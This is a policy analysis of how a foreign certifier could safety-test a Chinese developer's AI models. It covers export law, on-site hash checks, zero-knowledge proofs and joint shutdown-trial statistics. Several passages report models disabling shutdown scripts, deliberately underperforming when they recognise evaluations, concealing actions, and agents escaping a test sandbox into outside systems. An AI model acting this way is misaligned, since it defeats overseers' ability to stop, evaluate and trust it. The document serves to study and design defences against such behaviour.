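### What the certifier could see

In the hypothetical case, the certifier is outside China and asks the developer for six things. The table is based on the assumption that the October proposals become law unchanged.

| Item | Main rules | Who must consent | What remains uncertain |
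|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Outside the proposed export controls | Nobody, if the certifier respects the developer's licence | How much an American certifier may tell the developer in private |
| Access through an API | Outside the proposed export controls; the developer's terms of use apply | Nobody for a public service; the developer for a private model or for access without safety filters | Whether access to the model's internal activity counts as a transfer of technology |
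| Unreleased weights | Export catalogue; possibly the state secrets law | The developer, and the commerce and science ministries if a restricted model goes abroad | Whether an audit could get an automatic licence |
| Training records | Data, personal information and state secrets laws | The developer, and the CAC for important data or large amounts of personal information | Whether officials might classify the records later |
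| Staff interviews | Counter-espionage and state secrets laws | The developer and the employee | Which subjects relate to "national security and interests" |
| Incident reports | Data law and rules on software vulnerabilities | The developer, and possibly an agency that is investigating | Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability |

Access through an API is the best option. The developer could open its private model to the certifier for six weeks, switch off the safety filters and keep the weights on its own servers in Hangzhou. If the ministry's explanation holds, this would need no export licence, even for a restricted model. It would also provide the model access that Brundage and colleagues expect at AAL-1, their basic level of audit. Someone could use the model's answers to distil it, so the developer would want to limit the number of queries and forbid any training on the answers.

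Sending the private weights abroad would be slow at best. Under China's existing rules, a company must obtain a letter of intent before starting substantive negotiations to export a restricted technology to a foreign recipient. The ministries have 30 working days to decide on that letter. Once the parties have signed a contract, the licence can take another 15 working days. The two steps can take nine weeks even without delays, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

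Interviews carry the most personal risk. People who have had to surrender their passports, as some at DeepSeek reportedly have, will be reluctant to talk to a foreigner on video. The certifier could send its questions in advance and ask only about how the developer tests and releases models, avoiding customers, chips and government work. The answers would be rehearsed, but the certifier could still compare them with the records and with each other.

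The law can also restrict the sharing of incident reports. Rules from 2021 require the maker of a network product to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days, and they bar anyone from passing an unpublished vulnerability to a foreign organisation other than the maker. If an engineer at the certifier's Chinese partner finds a security flaw in the developer's login system, the engineer may tell the developer but not the certifier's head office. It is unclear whether the same rule covers a prompt that makes the model explain how to attack a water plant, or whether that counts as ordinary bad behaviour by a chatbot.

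### Examining a model without taking it away

If the weights cannot leave China, the certifier can send the test to the weights. A visit by a local partner might go like this:

1. The developer calculates a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and gives the string to the certifier.
2. The partner's staff bring the questions to a computer at the developer's office that has no internet connection.
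3. They run the model, mark the answers and check that the file still matches the hash.
4. They delete the questions from the computer, and only an agreed summary of the results leaves the building.

Keeping the model in the country avoids most of the export problem. A hash of the weights also prevents later disputes over which version the partner tested, without revealing anything useful about the weights themselves.

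The secrecy and espionage laws still apply, and local staff face most of the danger. All five people police detained at Mintz were Chinese. China's National Intelligence Law also requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, so the certifier should assume that the authorities could obtain any test questions it sends. That risk is tolerable for questions about shutdown, but it is a serious objection to sending detailed questions about pathogens, which the certifier's own government may forbid anyway.

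A more elegant method is a zero-knowledge proof, in which the developer proves that a hidden model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular answer, and the certifier learns nothing else about the model. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 1,000 answers would take up to about ten days. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving the same number of answers from a model with 2 trillion parameters would take over four years on one machine. Several hundred machines could do it within a week, and newer methods may be much faster.

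The proof has other limits besides cost. It shows which model gave the answer, but the certifier must still judge whether the answer is dangerous. It also cannot show that customers get the same model unless the developer keeps producing proofs for them too. Tests in which an agent works for hours with other software would be much harder to prove than single answers.

Hardware could provide similar evidence more cheaply. Some processors have a protected area that runs a program and signs a statement identifying the program and model weights it used. The certifier checks the signature instead of inspecting the model, but it has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the two sides disagree about which manufacturers to trust. The CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in a chip it sold in China, while many American officials would reject a signature from a Huawei chip,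 even one on China's list of "secure and reliable" products. The machine's owner can also cheat. In 2025, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors in an attack called *TEE.fail*. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which a developer has to its own machines.

The simplest concession is to publish only whether the model passed or failed. The public then learns nothing about how the model works or which attack succeeded, so officials have less to object to. But buyers also learn very little. In Fangcun's shutdown tests, for example, failure rates varied widely with the instructions, which a pass or fail result would not show.

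Officials are also more likely to object to publishing a fail than a pass. If only passes are published, developers can abuse the certificate by retesting a model until it passes. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck and the developer can quietly try ten times. The probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The certifier can prevent this by announcing each audit before it begins and reporting if it ends without a result. Readers would soon learn that a long silence after an announcement may mean the model failed.

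For this developer, the most practical combination is testing the private model from abroad through an API and sending the local partner to check the hash and the records. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth trying on a few of the most important answers. Hardware signatures would help once both governments trusted the same chip, which may take a while.

### Loss of control in the Party's journal

China's focus on security may shut outsiders out, but one can also argue that a government preoccupied with security will take loss of control of AI seriously and may want help with it. The best evidence for the second view comes from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal.

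In mid-November 2026, *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the global governance of AI. The essay discusses deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons, but it is more alarmed by the prospect of losing control of AI. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people intended and might even threaten human survival. The essay argues that no country could manage such risks alone. *Qiushi*'s website reissued the passages on risk on 27 November, so the editors were evidently willing to draw attention to them.

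According to a LessWrong post that month, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not a law, and only one sentence of it is about human extinction. Still, an official who wants to fund shutdown tests can now cite the Party's journal, which helps because Chinese officials pay close attention to such signals.

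Qing also identifies two problems that a certifier might help to solve. Governments agree on broad principles but have no basis for recognizing each other's standards for auditing algorithms and grading risks. Older technical assessment methods cannot predict what advanced agents will be able to do. Better tests would address both problems.

The essay's remedies, though, do not mention private certifiers and would give a foreign non-profit little role. Qing wants cooperation to go through the United Nations and the new World AI Cooperation Organization, and insists that each state may choose its own model of governance. Qing repeats Xi's objection to stretching the concept of national security but does not propose relaxing China's own secrecy rules.

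Qing also recommends starting with less sensitive subjects: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and services that improve people's lives. Qing lists joint risk assessment among the areas where distrust between the major powers has made cooperation difficult. Jia and Wang (2026) are more encouraging in *Governing AI before it governs us*, a commentary in the state-run China Daily. They call technical safety standards the "lowest common denominator among states" and a practical place to begin. *Qiushi*, which published Qing's essay, has far more authority than a newspaper commentary, so a certifier should expect officials to start with the subjects Qing recommends.

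The export proposals suggest that both arguments about security are partly right. In ifeng's transcript, the commerce ministry lists keeping AI under human control as one purpose of the restrictions and, in the same answer, offers dialogue with other countries about loss of control. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a Chinese researcher who describes the AI listings as a way to stop dangerous technology from spreading. Officials who believe that a model could escape human control have equally good reason to test it and to keep it away from foreigners. Greater concern about loss of control will probably lead to more state testing before it leads to any outside access.

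The certifier could still benefit from that concern if it chose its first case well. A disease-monitoring system at the hospital in Chengdu would fit *Qiushi*'s list of low-sensitivity subjects, and the certifier could test whether staff can always stop it. Examining the developer's strongest private model would be much more valuable, but that model would be a much worse first case.

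## Technical safety tests that both sides could accept

Disease monitoring may be an easier place to start, but scientists in China and the West often argue that technical safety research is common ground. A test of whether a model disables its shutdown software, for example, should give the same result in Chengdu and Frankfurt. If so, a Chinese laboratory could repeat a foreign certifier's tests and believe the results without first settling an argument about values. This is mostly true of shutdown tests but much less true of tests for hacking and biological weapons. Models that recognise when they are being tested are a problem for all of these tests.

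### Framework 3.0 on models that misbehave

The clearest official sign of common ground is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the drafting, and the drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre. The framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products.

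TC260 sorts the risks into three classes:

- Inherent risks lie in the technology itself: the models, algorithms and training data, and the computers and software that run them.
- Application risks arise when people use AI. They include agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure someone, and automated cyberattacks.
- Derivative risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, up to AI escaping human control.

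Loss of control is therefore a derivative risk, but its early signs appear among the inherent risks. TC260 warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box in the text cites industry reports that some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. In other reported cases, models recognised an evaluation and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Some also broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

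TC260 names no company, but the last example closely resembles a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week after the framework came out, a United Nations scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident, according to Sina's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026).

A certifier that proposes a shutdown test in Beijing can now cite a text written under the CAC's guidance, so it doesn't have to persuade officials that the problem exists. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists kill switches and evaluation systems among the measures in version 2.0 of the framework, so the idea of a remedy isn't new either. But officials may still have other priorities. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major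 state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

In the framework, TC260 also criticizes closed models on grounds that Western campaigners for audits could share. It objects that the vendor designs the safeguards alone, that the rules are opaque, and that outsiders struggle to audit them. This criticism applies equally to the hypothetical developer's private model, though some readers will take it as a criticism of American companies because most of the leading American models are closed. TC260 also warns that users can remove or weaken the safeguards on open models and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

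Officials involved in the framework see a role for outside assessors. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies says the framework combines self-assessment by companies, verification by third parties, and re-examination and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, says regular professional tests are still badly needed, including tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of guardrails.

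Neither Wang's list nor the framework mentions private or foreign assessors, and many of China's "third parties" belong to ministries. Still, Wang's list reads almost like a call for bids, and the framework's governance chapter has a section on regulatory sandboxes, where a pilot could fit well. The field is also young enough for a newcomer to contribute. When version 2.0 called for an AI safety assessment system, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the science of measuring AI safety was still immature, in China and everywhere else.

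### Joint evaluations first, recognition later

The World Internet Conference, which published Qiao and colleagues' study in November 2026, is close to the Chinese state. The CAC and the government of Zhejiang province organised it from 2014, and its secretary-general, Ren Xianliang, is a former deputy head of the CAC. The study also had foreign contributors, including a co-lead at Cambridge and a representative of the British Standards Institution. The study is best read as a statement of what well-connected Chinese experts and some foreign colleagues can agree on in public.

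Qiao and colleagues assessed the 24 countries by searching public documents for answers to 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a law requires AI incidents to be reported. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. They counted the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements" and gave no country an overall score.

At least ten of the countries (more than 40%) had such arrangements for independent verification. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had them for the indicator covering mutual recognition of certificates, cross-border disputes and enforcement. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

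The study's tier definitions make the first two results look better than they are. Under "independent verification", an assessment by the government's own regulator counts, so a country can reach the second tier without any assessor from outside the state. On the recognition indicator, a country can reach the second tier by taking part in a cross-border investigation and ruling against a foreign AI provider, as long as it also handles cross-border complaints or reviews foreign services. Only the top tier requires membership of an international recognition arrangement, which covers accreditation in general and includes nothing specific to AI. Probably far fewer than seven countries accept one another's AI safety certificates.

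The study is more useful on what to do next. It proposes three levels of verification:

- Reviewers compare a developer's safety commitments with its compliance records.
- Testers check how the model and the system around it behave.
- Engineers use technical methods, such as hardware that vouches for the model it runs and audits that protect confidential information.

The hypothetical certifier could offer the first two now and experiment with the third. Qiao and colleagues recommend that countries begin by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, and only gradually explore recognising each other's results. This is the right order because laboratories learn what each other's figures mean by running the same test. Governments that sign a recognition agreement before then may find that they have promised to accept results they do not understand.

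Other recommendations would help a certifier more directly. One is that evaluators distinguish a model's harmful capabilities from the risk that remains after safeguards, and disclose their conflicts of interest. Another is that governments use verification records in public procurement and key industries. If a Chinese ministry did this, the hospital in Chengdu might have a reason to ask for the certificate.

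### What scientists have agreed on

The broadest agreement between Chinese and Western researchers comes from a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part as individuals. They included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and the state research academy CAICT, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

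They agreed on four areas of research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and making society more resilient when something goes wrong. The priorities include better ways to evaluate models that can detect when they are being tested. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including that people must be able to interrupt an agent.

Casper and Mindermann argue that research on managing risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property. This exception is large for a certifier, because a developer's most informative materials, its private weights and training records, are all sensitive. Agreeing that a question deserves research also commits a contributor to very little. The document describes itself as scientific, not as policy, so a company doesn't have to run a test just because its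 employee helped write the document.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings that began in 2023, have produced more definite demands. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, scientists including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton proposed red lines for AI. They said no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead people about its ability to do these things. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that outsiders can verify. But the organisers invited people who already worried about these risks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a ministry would accept.

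The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, could give a certifier more practical help. The first version, from July 2025, connects test results with decisions. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and its development or deployment should stop if it crosses a "red line". A second version followed in July 2026. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs TC260's AI safety group and sat on the steering committee for the Singapore meeting, so he can share ideas quickly among all three.

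Rival countries could share some safety tests more safely than others. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Sharing a protocol for a shutdown test poses little risk on any of the three counts, unlike sharing a bank of questions about pathogens.

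The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes a shared instinct that somebody should test models for the worst dangers before release. But it predicts that some of the evaluations will stay classified, while scientists standardise others for open use.

Some of that standardisation has started. People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that 29 of the 78 are foundational and 49 concern particular sectors, such as smart cities. China has also worked with other countries on a guideline for generative AI risks such as deepfakes and model poisoning. Most of the 78 standards probably have little to do with models that resist shutdown.

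Four engineers at China Mobile have proposed tests that are closer to what the certifier needs. Their draft, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sets out 55 measures of an agent's security, with static, dynamic and attack-and-defence tests. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed, so its publication implies no endorsement. The foreign certifier could also submit its own draft without asking permission in Beijing or Washington.

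### Who could host a shared test

The Chinese government would presumably favour the World AI Cooperation Organization. TC260's framework describes it as an authoritative and open platform for aligning governance rules and technical standards. The organisation could maintain test tools in several languages, train evaluators from countries that have none, and publish the results of joint tests. But China initiated it, so American laboratories would be wary of it. It is also an intergovernmental body, so a private certifier could expect at most to serve as a technical adviser.

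The main Western-led body, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has more experience of testing. Formerly known as the network of AI safety institutes, it had founding members including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. Qiao and colleagues record that members tested AI agents together in 2025, and that in February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. A Chinese laboratory could follow those practices without joining, which would make its results easier to compare with those of members.

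Singapore may be the most promising host for a first test. Its government belongs to the network and has twice brought Chinese and Western scientists together to agree on research priorities. It could invite one laboratory from each side, lend them neutral computers and keep the records.

China's accreditation body and its American counterparts already accept each other's laboratory accreditations. But this does not oblige a regulator to accept a foreign test result, as the FCC's decision on Chinese laboratories shows. Chinese law also has no procedure for an individual foreign certifier to obtain mutual recognition. A shared test therefore has to be useful even if no government recognises it, for example because a bank in Frankfurt trusts two laboratories that agree more than it trusts either alone.

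### Three hundred shutdown trials

Suppose a laboratory in London and another in Shanghai test one of the hypothetical developer's open-weight models. Both can download it, so neither needs access to anything secret. In each trial, the model works on a task as an agent, an operator orders it to stop, and the laboratory records whether the model stops within a minute and does not interfere. The London laboratory runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures.

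The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the probability of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A model that failed more than about 1% of the time would therefore produce such a clean result less than one time in twenty. Statisticians approximate this 1% threshold by dividing three by the number of trials.

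| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

A failure rate of at most 1% is reassuring for an agent that books hotel rooms. But if companies stop such agents 10,000 times a day, that bound allows up to 100 failures a day, which would be unacceptable in a power station.

The test can also fail a fairly good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so about 74% of the time. Fangcun AI measured a rate of 2% for DeepSeek's model when it was explicitly told to allow the shutdown, and a model with that rate would pass about 0.2% of the time.

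This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the London laboratory wrote only ten scenarios and ran each one 30 times, it would still have 300 trials, but the model might behave the same way on every run of a scenario. In the extreme case, the 300 trials would contain no more information than ten, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 1%. A laboratory could easily make a weak test look thorough this way, and a reader who saw only the total number of trials would not notice.

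Before either laboratory accepts the other's result, they need to agree on the following:

| What to agree on | How it could change the result |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Guardrails, extra tools or a longer time for reasoning can change the model's behaviour |
| Instructions and language | An explicit order to allow the shutdown greatly reduced the failures in Fangcun's tests |
| Definition of failure | One laboratory might count only a disabled script, the other also a delay or an attempt to save a copy |
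| Scenarios | Few scenarios with many repeats give a falsely low bound |
| Invalid trials | A laboratory that discards every crash may discard some failures as well |
| Number of trials | A laboratory that may add trials whenever it likes can stop at a convenient moment |
| Marking | Two models used as judges may classify the same log differently |

The laboratories will probably take longest to agree on what counts as failure. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI for dangerous behaviour, divides loss of control into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. A model that finishes writing a file before it stops would presumably be a deviation at most, and one that copies itself to another computer would be more serious. The laboratories could report these two behaviours separately, so that neither laboratory has to accept the other's view of how bad a delay is.

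The two laboratories should also test each other, as chemical laboratories do by circulating samples of known composition. Singapore could train a version of the model to resist shutdown 5% of the time and send it to both laboratories without telling them which version it is. In 300 trials, each should find about 15 failures, though chance could easily produce anything from 8 to 22. A laboratory that found none would have either faulty equipment or a motive to overlook failures, and either would be worth knowing before anyone relied on its certificates.

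The laboratories also need a rule for handling disagreement. If the London laboratory finds no failures in 300 trials and the Shanghai laboratory finds four in 300, the difference could easily be chance. If both were measuring the same failure rate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. If the counts are zero and six, that probability drops to about 3%, and the laboratories should compare their logs. If neither finds a failure and their scenarios differ, they can pool their results, which lowers the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.5%.

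Regulators can accept the same measurement and still set different pass marks. A British regulator might want the bound below 0.1% while a Chinese one accepts 1%, and both could use the same 600 trials as a starting point. The foreign certifier could quote the pooled result to the bank in Frankfurt, and its Chinese partner to the hospital in Chengdu. The procedure would be similar for the private model, but the developer would have to provide API access and prove which version it was running.

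### Hacking and biology tests

A shutdown test gives an attacker nothing useful, but in tests for dangerous capabilities, the questions, methods and even the score can be sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen lists the steps that a poorly trained person would find difficult, together with the correct answers.

The test result can also do harm. If the certifier reports that an open-weight model gives excellent help with biological weapons, people who want to build them learn which model to download. According to Casper and Mindermann, AI already outperforms experts with doctorates on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and users can consistently get around the safeguards. The only good time to run this test is before the developer publishes the weights, when it can still act on a bad result.

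Governments have another reason for secrecy, because a hacking test measures a capability that their intelligence services want. A rival could learn from a detailed report which attacks a model can carry out and where it gets stuck. American and Chinese laboratories are therefore unlikely to exchange their hardest test questions, even if their scientists have signed joint statements.

The two sides' laboratories could exchange even less information if each kept its test questions secret and ran them on the same three old open-weight models, whose abilities are well known. If both tests ranked those models in the same order, with similar gaps between their scores, there would be some reason to believe that the tests measure the same thing. Each laboratory could then report a new model's score relative to the old models' scores. This method would be cruder than the shutdown test because neither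 laboratory could find errors in questions it had never seen.

Test results are hard to interpret, as one recent Chinese model shows. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and removed material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that month, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

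Moonshot deserves credit for giving up some capability for safety, which few developers do in public. The model's failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new model was potentially 57.5 points better at hacking than its predecessor, and removing the hacking material took away only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. A competent programmer with no training in hacking can work out much of how to do it, and models may be able to as well.

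A certifier with an 85% limit would have passed the model because of this measure, and one with a 50% limit would have failed it with or without the material. Science does not determine the right limit, which depends on how quickly defenders can repair their software and how much a country would lose by giving up a model that also helps those defenders.

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone can try to train the missing skills back in. Casper and Mindermann consider careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, which suggests that Moonshot chose a sensible method. They also want evaluators to retrain open models for harm and test what they can then do. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the informative figure would be its score after, say, $10,000 of additional training in hacking. If the score returned to 90%, removing the skills would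 have delayed misuse only briefly.

Neither government would want the retrained model to cross a border, and China's proposed export rules might forbid it. The two sides could agree on a training budget and a method, do the training separately and compare the final scores.

### Values in the choice of tests

Even a well-designed test depends on someone's choice of what to measure. TC260's list of inherent risks is mostly technical, but it also includes a complaint that certain countries use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. The list treats outputting illegal information as the same general kind of failure as failing to resist an attack. An American reviewer could accept most of the list but would object to these parts.

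There is also disagreement about urgency. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026) describes a dilemma for policymakers, who cannot wait for major damage before acting but should not treat every uncertainty as an immediate threat. A government's view of urgency affects which tests it funds. A ministry that considers loss of control a distant possibility will spend its budget on deepfakes and fraud, even if it accepts the results of shutdown tests.

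The choice of scenarios can unintentionally reintroduce politics. Suppose one of the 300 tasks has the agent collecting reports of a local protest when the order to stop arrives. In the Chinese laboratory, the model might refuse the task before the trial began, and the laboratory would have to decide whether to count this as a success, a failure or an invalid trial. A task such as sorting invoices would be better. The two laboratories can leave political content to separate criteria without weakening the shutdown test.

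A shutdown test with dull scenarios and separate pass marks is about as neutral as such a test can be. The same approach works for testing whether an agent stays within its permissions, keeps accurate logs of its actions, and reports its own mistakes. Anyone who has to work with the agent, including a Party official, benefits when it does these things.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluators in London and Shanghai could agree on every detail of a safety test and still both misjudge a model, because it may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested. Chinese and Western evaluators have both noticed this problem, and TC260 lists it as a threat to the validity of safety evaluations.

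One recent result is discouraging. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose the same were true of the hypothetical developer's model in the shutdown test. It would suspect a test in 288 of the 300 trials and apparently not in the other 12. If only those 12 show how the model behaves in normal use, the upper bound on the failure rate is 22%, not 1%. The laboratory would need to run about 7,500 trials to get 300 in which the model showed no suspicion.

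This calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. The figure from Britain also concerns a different model and different tests. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so even the 12 trials might include some that the model recognised.

Joint work could somewhat reduce the problem of models behaving differently when they suspect a test. The laboratories could build scenarios from records of real use, with the developer's permission, so that the trials resemble ordinary use. They could also tell the model in half of the trials that it is being tested and compare the results. If it fails 0% of the time when told and 4% when not, a clean score is weak evidence of safety. With open weights, they can also look for the internal activity that accompanies the model's suspicion of a test, suppress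 it and run the trials again.

That last method gives the hypothetical developer's published models an advantage over its private one. Published scenarios may end up in the training data of the next model version, which would then recognise them more easily. The two laboratories should therefore publish the protocol and a few examples, keep most of the scenarios to themselves, and write new ones for every model they test. Until they have a better solution, an honest certificate would give the 1% bound alongside the share of trials in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested.
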